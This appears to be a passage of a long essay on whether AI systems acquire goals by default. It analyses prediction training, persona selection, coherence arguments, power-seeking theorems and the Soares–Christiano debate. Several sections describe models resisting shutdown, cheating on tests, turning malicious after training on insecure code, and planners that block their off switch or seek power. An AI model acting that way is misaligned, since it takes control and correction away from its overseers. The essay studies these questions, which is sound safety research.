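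Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that learning to predict people doesn't make a model similar to them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and if it did, she would start confusing one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse. They conclude that a model isn't kind just because it talks kindly.

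But the same reasoning applies to bad traits. If predicting drunks doesn't make the actress drunk, then predicting ambitious people shouldn't make a model ambitious. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that whatever produces the model's humanlike text is unknown and not very human. They may well be right, but something can be very unlike a human without wanting anything. Their argument is no reason to think that prediction training alone would add a goal.

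### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far the text has stayed fixed whatever the model predicted, but some predictions affect what they predict. Suppose a model forecasts the chance that a small bank will fail this month, and the bank's depositors read the forecast. Suppose also that either of two forecasts would be self-fulfilling. If the model publishes 50%, enough depositors withdraw their money that the bank has a 50% chance of failing. If it publishes 90%, more of them withdraw and the chance is 90%.

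Both forecasts are accurate, but they don't score equally well. Squared error counts a failure as 1 and survival as 0, and squares the gap between the forecast and the result. For a self-fulfilling forecast *p*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5 and 0.09 for the forecast of 0.9. The logarithmic loss ranks them the same way, at 0.69 and 0.33.

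If a training process publishes forecasts, waits for the results and rewards the best scores, it will therefore favour a forecast of 0.9, although publishing it makes the bank much more likely to fail. This doesn't require the model to have a goal of harming banks. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1 would also have an expected error of 0.09, so the score rewards forecasts that make the outcome predictable, whether the bank fails or survives.

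Old records don't have this effect. Suppose an archive covers many similar banks, half of which failed. A forecast of 0.5 again has an expected error of 0.25, but a forecast of 0.9 now has

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41.

The depositors in the archive can't react to the forecast, so 0.9 is simply a bad one.

Even with live results, the forecast depends on how the program updates the model. If the program takes each result as given and moves the forecast towards it, it doesn't reward the model for having caused the result. The forecast may then settle at either value, depending on how depositors react to forecasts close to each one. The forecast is pushed towards 0.9 when something compares whole forecasts, or whole models, by how well they turned out. Reinforcement learning can do this, and so can a company that runs two forecasting systems for a year and keeps the one with the better record.

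*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* maps the terms of the simulator view onto those of predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain is a generative model that minimises its prediction error. On this theory, an animal can reduce the error by revising its prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. During pretraining on a finished archive, a model can only revise its predictions. Once people reward it for how its published predictions turn out, it can also act to make them come true.

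### Search inside a predictor

Good prediction may also require something like planning. To predict a grandmaster's next move in a position that isn't in its training data, a model needs some way to tell good moves from bad ones, and very accurate predictions would probably require it to look several moves ahead. Predicting the middle of a difficult proof poses a similar problem. An agent uses this same sort of search for means to an end when it acts.

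When a predictor searches for a way to reach a goal, the goal belongs to the person whose text it is predicting. In a grandmaster's chess game, the model looks for a winning move because a grandmaster would play one. If the record shows that both players are eight years old, the best prediction may be a blunder, and always predicting a winning move would increase the training loss. The search could become dangerous if it served a goal of the model's own, but training on fixed text doesn't reward that. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a simulation inside a predictor doesn't usually "leak out" and turn the predictor into the thing it predicts.

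Training on prediction may sometimes give a network a goal in the world, but the more serious risk probably comes later, if someone trains the network for results. By then it may already be able to search, plan and model other people, and those abilities could be most of what it needs to pursue a goal, even if pretraining gave it none.

### How one character becomes the assistant

A developer can get a rough assistant from a base model without further training. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. A helpful reply was then the most likely continuation, so the model wrote one. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, makes this behaviour the default. Marks and colleagues describe this process with what they call the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches the network to simulate many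 characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The RLHF Book's teaching slides, *Shoggoths*, describe the same sequence.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that the training raised the probability of a certain kind of character, since someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. When researchers changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was the same. If training only strengthened habits, the wording of the request should have mattered much less. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that marks a model's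 assistant-like behaviour. The pattern already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

Anthropic's short summary *The persona selection model* complicates the case for passivity. It reports that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. People have wants, so a human-like character may have some too, even if nobody trained them in. But the character is an assistant, and a good human assistant mostly does what people ask, though she also takes some initiative and may object to certain orders.

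The character can also pick up goals from fiction. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The goal more likely came from familiar stories about dangerous AI. Because the phrase also prompted the model to make up a secret goal, the result is poor evidence that it had this goal beforehand.

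In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that developers left the assistant character badly underdefined, and that models fill in the gaps partly from what people write about AI. In a later reply to readers, nostalgebraist says that most and perhaps all of the notable qualities of current assistants came either from early human choices, sometimes thoughtless ones, or from models trying to fill in missing details. If so, warnings about hostile AI could, like the bank forecast, help produce what they describe.

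Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that discussing future misalignment has a substantial effect. An experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, now provides some evidence against his view. Increasing the share of pretraining text that described badly behaved AI made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect. But the researchers changed the proportions deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary writing about AI risk matters.

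### Whether anything besides the character has goals

If all of an assistant's goals belong to its character, builders who want a passive system mainly have to get the character right. One reader of *the void* doubts it is that simple, because some models cheat on tasks or resist shutdown in tests even though, when asked, the assistant says it would not do these things. The reader suggests that training instilled something slightly different from the character the developers described.

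Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether the network has aims of its own. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at one extreme and holds that the network does have its own aims and wears the assistant as a mask. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims at all. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a "router", a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, if a company rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking, the network could learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. None of the characters would want to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to.

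Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of a model's goals to belong to the characters it simulates. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the model already has. Adapting an existing ability to simulate goal-directed people is also probably easier than building a new kind of agency from nothing. Neither reason is decisive, since networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human character to draw on. They expect the first reason to weaken as companies do more post-training, though they had not found their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

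One of their experiments suggests that a finished assistant is not a pure predictor. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers ran fifty versions with different tasks and the sides swapped, and the model systematically gave the higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. The base model typically stayed near 50%.

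The model was completing the user's words here, so the assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. The network may have taken on the assistant's preferences as its own, or it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the assistant's way. The assistant's traits may also have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which explanation is right. Under each explanation, further training had biased a prediction towards what the assistant prefers. This has no consequences when the coin is imaginary, but a forecast with the same bias could change real outcomes if people acted on it, as the depositors did.

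## Whether rational choice implies goals

How selection and prediction training affect motivation depends on how each process works. Another argument is that any sufficiently capable AI must act as if it maximised expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. If this argument succeeds, it applies however people make the AI.

A system's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how strongly it prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a travel assistant has a utility of 10 for getting its user to Lisbon on time, 6 for getting her there a day late and 0 for not getting her there at all. One flight has a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of never leaving, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A second flight is equally likely to arrive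 on time or a day late, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. An expected utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it would book the first flight.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss of something it values. Accepting such trades would probably make a system less competent, so a sophisticated system is unlikely to accept them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who criticises the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, observes that writers on AI risk typically go on to suggest that an agent that maximises expected utility will probably look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist being shut down.

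### Three swaps and a theorem

The standard example of exploitation is a money pump. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap one option for another it prefers. The system starts with A, and a trader offers it C for A plus 1 unit, which it accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and finally A for B, at the same price each time. After one round the system has A again and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can start over.

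No utility function fits these preferences. The utility of A would have to be higher than that of B, which would have to be higher than that of C, which would have to be higher than that of A. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem sets out exactly which preferences do fit one. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

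- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

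An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can represent it as maximising expected utility. We can work out the utilities from its choices. Suppose the travel assistant prefers a direct flight to a connecting one, and a connecting flight to none. Suppose it is also indifferent between a certain connecting flight and a lottery with an 80% chance of the direct flight and a 20% chance of no flight. If we give the direct flight a utility of 1 and no flight a utility of 0, the connecting flight must have a utility of 0.8. We can then predict that the assistant will take the connecting flight over a 70% chance of the direct one.

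The theorem therefore gives a compact description of consistent preferences. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, but a hundred numbers are enough to predict the choice between any two outcomes or any two lotteries over them. The theorem doesn't specify where the preferences come from or what they are about. It also doesn't involve trades or losses, which appear only in money-pump arguments that a capable system will satisfy the axioms.

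### A machine that never moves

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility, in this sense, doesn't imply having a goal. Suppose a machine never moves, and its utility is 1 for every history of the world in which it stays still and 0 for every history in which it moves. The machine isn't trying to do anything, yet it always gets the highest possible utility, and nobody can pump money out of it because it never accepts a trade.

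The same trick works for any behaviour. The research group AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Knowing only that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

Shah's example of a twitching robot also shows why the usual dangers don't follow from this kind of maximising. A robot that worked out how to twitch as often as possible might guard its power supply, because it can't twitch without power. A robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator won't guard anything. We can describe both robots as maximisers, but only the first uses its utility function to choose what to do.

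One could fairly object that neither the motionless machine nor the twitching robot is intelligent. Shah replies that such a machine could in principle contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its actions, though he agrees that nobody would build one. But then the reason to expect goals is a fact about what people build, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of rational choice.

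### If only outcomes count

The best reply to Shah is that his utility functions are the wrong kind, because they assign value to whole histories, including the machine's own movements. If utility can depend only on the resulting state of the world, such as which tickets the user has and how much money is left, a system can't get utility just for behaving as it did. The three swaps are then a clear loss, since they end with the same ticket and less money.

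With this restriction, Shah's construction no longer works. But the restriction needs a defence, because an agent may reasonably care about more than where it ends up. A traveller who takes a train from Leeds to York, another to Hull and a third back to Leeds has wasted her money if she only wanted to be in Leeds, but not if she enjoys train rides. People also want AI systems to care about how they do things. For example, an assistant might refuse to book a ticket through an account under an invented name, even if its user would end up with the same ticket and bank balance as with an honest booking.

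There may be good reasons to expect some AI systems to care mainly about outcomes. For example, developers who reward a system for results will tend to weed out behaviour that keeps returning it to where it started. This is plausible, but then training explains why the system has a goal, and the money pump argument only explains why its choices will be consistent once it has one.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but proposes another way to exclude trivial cases. Behaviour would count as goal-directed if describing it as utility maximisation makes the description shorter. "It tries to win" is a much shorter description of a strong chess program than a list of its moves in every position. The twitching robot fails the test because its utility function is a copy of its movements. The test is sensible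 and close to Sutton's idea that a goal is a useful way of thinking about a system. But it only lets us recognise goal-directed systems, and we would still need a reason to think that every capable system would pass.

Grace (2021) argues more modestly, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that coherence creates pressure towards goals even if it doesn't logically require them. A system might notice its own wasteful choices and correct them, its makers might correct them, or less wasteful systems might replace it. This seems right for a system that already cares somewhat about outcomes. If it wants to save money but has a few circular preferences, it has a reason to remove them, and it may become more single-minded as a result. The pressure is much weaker on a system that doesn't care about outcomes at all, because it loses nothing it values by making wasteful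 choices. Its makers may still want to change it for their own purposes.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley thinks the argument fails even earlier. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. The argument relies on supposed "coherence theorems", according to which an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can face a guaranteed loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem also covers dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

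An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to, because it can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. But it may well still have no preference, even with the extra dollar. It then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single scale of utility can represent its preferences.

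Gaps can also expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent can take the egg with a dollar now, or go on to choose between the plain egg and the album. It has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it might go on and then take the plain egg, losing a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't require this, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under that policy, it takes the album after passing up the egg with the dollar.

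Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump against Completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume Completeness. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those three arguments don't apply to it.

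The policy requires memory, so a model that retains nothing between calls couldn't follow it unless its scaffold recorded the rejected options. It also makes the agent's choice between the egg and the album depend on what happened earlier, so someone who insists that only outcomes count might not accept it. Still, a sophisticated system should be able to keep a list of rejected options. Thornley seems right that avoiding exploitation doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes.

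Competence also probably doesn't require a system to be impossible to exploit. A surgeon could have circular preferences about holiday destinations and still be excellent at surgery. She may never lose money because of them unless someone notices and exploits them. Similarly, an AI has good reason to avoid the bad trades it is likely to encounter, but much less reason to protect itself against every conceivable trade.

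Bales also concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks its failure points towards more nuanced and plausible arguments. He recommends using several models of advanced AI. He suggests that working out what goals, if any, a system is likely to develop is sometimes more important than finding a formal model of how it makes decisions.

### The power-seeking theorems

A second group of results assumes that agents maximise reward and describes what most of them would do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a numerical reward to each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy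 collects as much reward as possible over time.

A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches a single end state and stays there permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a hallway with three doors, each leading to a different end state. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so the reward for passing through the hallway makes no difference.

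Now draw the rewards for the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Going left is best only if the highest reward is on the left, so

P(right is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If the left-hand state is shutdown, three quarters of these randomly chosen goals give the agent a reason to avoid it, even though none of them has to be about survival. With one shutdown state and 999 others that the agent can reach by staying on, the proportion rises to 99.9%.

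Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has gone left can expect a reward of 0.5, while one that has gone right can pick the best of three rewards and expect 0.75. Going right therefore gives the agent more power, and is also the best choice for most goals.

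Their theorems don't require independent rewards. If any four rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, are assigned to the end states in every possible order, the 10 is on the right in 18 of the 24 arrangements. More generally, when one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, the larger set does at least as well, under certain conditions, when we count all the rearrangements of a reward function. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with optimal policies for average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

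The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent at the fork cares only about the next state's reward, it compares the left-hand end state with the hallway. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the probability of going right falls from 3/4 to 1/2. An agent with a very short horizon has no general tendency to keep its options open.

The number of end states also depends partly on how we draw the model. If we count shutdown in three different rooms as three end states, each side has three states and the probability is again 1/2. Even in the original model, shutdown is no less likely to be optimal than any other single end state. The agent usually avoids shutdown because the alternative is a large group of states, and it would usually avoid any one member of that group too. Turner and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to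 settle in any particular spot in a room.

### What the fork assumes

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they prove their results only for optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements of rewards more likely than others, but they think it may be hard to find arrangements that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

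*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the results from optimal agents to a wide range of procedures that someone can point at different outcomes by changing a setting. These include any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes. Suppose an agent at the fork picks the best end state 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Over all 24 arrangements, it still goes right three times in four. So does an agent that always picks the *worst* end state. The tendency comes from choosing among end states when more of them are on one side, so the agent doesn't have to be especially clever.

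Whether this applies to real AI systems depends on how they choose. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. A system might instead have learned habits that earned reward in training, without aiming at reward or any other outcome. In that case, we could infer little about it from the theorem.

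The main problem with applying this calculation to default motivation is that it covers only agents that already have a goal. In each of the 24 arrangements, one end state is better than the others. When we draw rewards from a continuous distribution, the chance that all four are equal is zero, so we exclude agents that don't care where they end up before we start counting. We therefore can't use the result that three quarters of goals favour going right to estimate how many systems will have a goal.

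Philosophers have also questioned what the results imply about agents that do have goals. J. Dmitri Gallow and Thorstad distinguish the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it. Thorstad doubts the second claim because agents care about things other than power.

A defender of the theorems could answer that a reward function can include everything an agent cares about. If the agent at the fork has promised to go left, the reward for going left can be higher. But when we draw rewards at random, we ignore how an agent's concerns are usually related. A system with even a moderate concern for people would give a low reward to every state in which it had disempowered them, however many such states there were. Thorstad's objection then becomes a doubt about whether random reward functions are a good guide to the goals AI systems will have.

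Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He formalises the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals and finds at least an element of truth in it. But he thinks it may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The ranking is easy at the fork, since three doors are more than one. It would be harder to decide whether an AI gains more power from a year's use of a data centre or from a government minister's trust, because each would help with things the other wouldn't. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. The idea is therefore least informative about early systems with modest opportunities.

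### Consistency without a goal

A completely unmotivated system can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If it is indifferent between all outcomes, it ranks all lotteries equally, so its preferences are complete and transitive. The other two axioms only apply to an agent that prefers one thing to another. We can represent the system by giving every outcome a utility of zero, in which case every action, including doing nothing, maximises its expected utility. No trade can leave it worse off by its own standards, because it ranks every outcome equally.

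The user can still lose money. Nobody would give a bank card to an assistant that accepted every trade, so builders will want it to follow its user's preferences while it works for her. Those preferences need to be reasonably consistent during the task, but they don't have to last after it ends.

This gets harder when several tasks draw on the same resources. Suppose three colleagues share an assistant and a travel budget. On Monday, one of them asks it to change the team's booking from Lisbon to Faro. On Tuesday, another asks it to change the booking to Porto, and on Wednesday the third asks it to change the booking back to Lisbon. Each change costs £1. The assistant has done what each person asked, but the team has spent £3 and has the same booking it started with.

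The builders could prevent this by giving the assistant a standing goal of protecting the budget, which would carry over from one task to the next. They could also have it ask all three colleagues before changing a shared booking, or limit the number of changes. Any of these would stop the loss, and the money pump gives them no reason to prefer the standing goal.

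## Whether long tasks require wanting

An assistant needs consistent preferences while it works on a task. Booking a flight might take ten minutes, but building a factory might take five years, and a system that pursues the same target for that long is harder to call unmotivated.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) answers people who had noticed that language models were clever without seeming to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He replies that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing. He claims that these two observations are more or less the same fact, and that AI succeeding at long tasks without also wanting more would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

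He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals.

### Twenty steps and a retry

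Suppose a project has 20 steps and a system has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If a single failure ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the system can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The chance of success then rises to 0.9975²⁰, or 95%.

Retries matter more as projects get longer. With 200 steps and no retries, the system would succeed about once in 28,000 attempts. One retry per step raises the success rate to 61%, and two raise it to 98%.

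To retry a step, a system has to detect the failure and remember what it was trying to do. If it detects only half its failures, its chance of finishing the 20-step project is 59%. A system that drifts towards a new aim after each failure will hardly ever finish a long project.

But a program can retry without wanting anything in a worrying sense, as when it resends a failed upload. Soares's argument also depends on the claim that obstacles in a large, surprising world are seldom so repetitive. If the factory's steel supplier goes bankrupt, resending the order won't help. The system has to find another supplier or redesign the roof to use less steel, and next month it will face a different kind of problem. Soares thinks the way to succeed at such projects is probably to become good at removing obstacles in general while returning to the same target.

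One reviewer voted against including the post in a collection of the year's best but thought it contained a useful idea. People who worry about AI are glad that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, but this disappoints investors who want an AI that can run a company, and they are paying people to change it.

Soares adds a second claim, which he says he supports with even less argument. The system must pursue *some* target to do well, but that target need not be the one people trained it on or asked for. An alien observer might have thought early humans wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, until humans invented birth control. (One commenter doubted that an attentive alien would have made this mistake, since an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE already contains contraceptive recipes.) If both claims are true, training for long tasks could produce a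 system that pursues an unknown target and removes whatever obstacles it meets, including people who try to shut it down.

### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments. He agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he thinks Soares overstates the connection with long tasks. His example is a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y, it probably didn't want X and was just good at working out which actions lead to which results.

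If someone connects this system to tools and tells it to achieve X, it will often succeed even when obstacles appear. By Soares's definition, it then wants X. Christiano doesn't object to this use of the word, but he points out that the user can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to find out what it wants by testing it.

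He therefore thinks the argument switches between two meanings of "want". Its first premise is that if a system completes a long task, it wanted to complete it, which is true by definition. Its second premise is that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. That is plausible only if the user can't change what the system wants, which the definition doesn't establish.

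Christiano also thought the evidence was already against Soares. AI systems were handling longer and longer tasks without showing stubborn wants, which in his view should have changed some minds. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing similar posts when AI had made research and development ten times faster.

One of Soares's defenders offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. It checks whether a model trained only on text from before 1990, when asked what superintelligent machines should do, comes up with the indirect answers that people worked out later. This would be a good test of original thinking, but it isn't obvious that a model would need a lasting want to pass it.

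Christiano expects a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations to be particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly goes with it. He thinks this becomes more likely as models get more competent, and that the length of the task isn't especially important.

Another defender replied that Soares had claimed only that long-task ability correlates with wanting, not with hidden, uncontrollable wanting. On this view, we should first agree that capable systems will want things and then argue about whether people can see and control those wants. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but the people Soares was answering had not denied that a model could pursue a target someone gave it, so on this reading he does little to answer them.

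Another comment suggests that a harmless long-term want might resemble the many human wants that people acquire and later drop without resistance. Someone can open an apple-pie business when pies are profitable and close it when they aren't, without trying to preserve the aim of making pies. Someone replied that the owner's wish for money lasts much longer than the business. With an AI assistant, though, the lasting wish could be the user's rather than the AI's.

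### The chess program's off switch

Soares concedes that chess programs already show some wanting, since they reach checkmate however the opponent moves. One commenter objected that a chess program does nothing if the opponent flips the board over. The commenter argued that either the program wants to win, in which case we can predict little about real-world behaviour from wanting in this sense, or it doesn't, in which case a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

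The best answer is that the chess program ignores the flipped board because its search covers only legal moves. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning if play continues, and a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off first, which counts as not winning. Its overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If we add an action that blocks the switch, the same search will find that this action raises the chance to 90%, and the program will choose it without needing any new drive. Unlike a chess program, a general system may already have information about switches and owners.

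The builders could subtract points for blocking the switch. This would be easy in a game where blocking is a single labelled move, but in an office, hundreds of ordinary-looking actions might have the same effect, such as copying a file to another machine or scheduling a job for the weekend.

This example also shows a gap in Christiano's reply. A new prompt may work well for redirecting a system between tasks, but in the middle of a task it stops the system from reaching its present target, and a planner that foresees this could have a reason to prevent it. Whether it does depends largely on the target. A cancellation is an obstacle if the target is "buy the ticket", but it is new information about the target if the target is "do what the user currently wants". The reviewer who criticised Soares's post makes the related point that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act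 with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict.

### An oracle that designs a power plant

Another commenter proposed a way to do long tasks without an agent. An oracle could supply the design for a fusion power plant, explain how to get the materials and describe how to manage the project. People would then build the plant.

Soares had already given a reason to doubt this, which one of his defenders quoted. He argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write down a complete plan in advance. In chess, for example, if the opponent has about 30 legal replies each time, a plan that covers the next ten replies needs 30¹⁰ branches, about 590 trillion. A research project is even harder to plan, because a surprising result may require concepts that nobody had when the project started.

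Soares concludes that the oracle could fail to find a plan or run out of time, and would then be useless. It could also produce a plan that includes running a capable reasoner during the project, or it could give people one step at a time and ask them to keep sending it observations. In the last two cases, something intelligent is still steering the project, and people need to be able to trust it.

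Christiano's supporters are happy with an oracle that people keep consulting. They see no important difference between asking for the best action once and asking again whenever something changes. One of them describes how a company might train a system for a six-month project, such as building a power plant. A person reviews the system's work an hour at a time and rates how useful it looks for the final objective. The system may then learn to do what a reviewer will approve of within the hour, a much nearer target than a finished plant. Training on the final results would also be very expensive, because each result would take six months to arrive.

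This seems to show that a series of answers can complete a long project even if the system giving them wants nothing long-term. The person supplies the continuity by asking about the same project each morning. Soares's side can fairly reply that this person may not understand the answers. If the oracle says to replace a valve with one made of an unfamiliar alloy and the engineers can't see why, they keep the project going but contribute very little judgement. The reviews would also slow the project and might make the result worse, as the participant who proposed them acknowledges.

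### The model or the whole machine

Part of this dispute is about what counts as the system. A calculator built into a guided missile still has no preferences about the world outside its sums, even though the missile steers towards a target. Similarly, a language model can lack such preferences even when the model and its scaffold together pursue a goal.

One of Christiano's supporters thinks the distinction is good news. In 2023's agents, people wrote the prompts and loops that kept the model on its target, and they could read its intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager thinks about the long term. A critic replied that companies work only because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy theirs. The supporter agreed but said that those wants may not need to be long-term, and that their time span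 matters a great deal for how dangerous an AI is.

A defender of Soares could reply that any harm comes from the whole machine. People will want it to handle more obstacles without asking for help, so they will keep giving it more responsibility. It could eventually become dangerous even if no one has trained a network with goals of its own.

That is a good reason to judge safety by the combined system, but where the target is stored still affects what people can do about it. If it is a line in a text file, someone can delete the line and restart the program, though this may not be enough if the model's weights contain a strong tendency to get back on course. People on both sides of the exchange thought that a lot of reinforcement learning, which can reward persistence directly, might build that tendency into the weights.

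### The first system to do decisive science

In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed about the narrower question of whether the first AI able to do a "pivotal" task would have to be an agent. A pivotal task is an achievement large enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI later on. One candidate is doing a large amount of groundbreaking science.

Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence and agency are closely linked. He applies an argument like the money pump to the parts of a mind. Training makes many small corrections that stop a system from trading in wasteful circles, and its parts come to point the same way, like photons in a laser, without a central mechanism forcing them to. He believes that this alignment gives a mind its power.

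Ngo is less sure. He imagines someone watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world will already have solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Humans took over without solving it, because evolution shaped their intelligence for tasks more like building civilisations. AI might instead become very good at science while it is still comparatively bad at gaining power. Ngo accepts that this hope has a limit, because at some point a system would be general enough to take over easily even if that was not what it did best.

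In a later discussion, one participant objected that gaining power is often the easiest way to do something hard. A person who had to win at chess would get a strong chess program rather than spend years studying openings, and an AI that had to write a superb poem might likewise begin by gathering resources. Ngo answered that a highly agentic AI would probably misbehave on almost *any* task, so the example doesn't help us work out how agentic the first capable system will be. Another participant suggested that an AI able to build a billion-dollar company in a competitive industry would surely be dangerous, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general. This argument is more persuasive for business than for mathematics, which doesn't involve an opponent.

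### How far task lengths have grown

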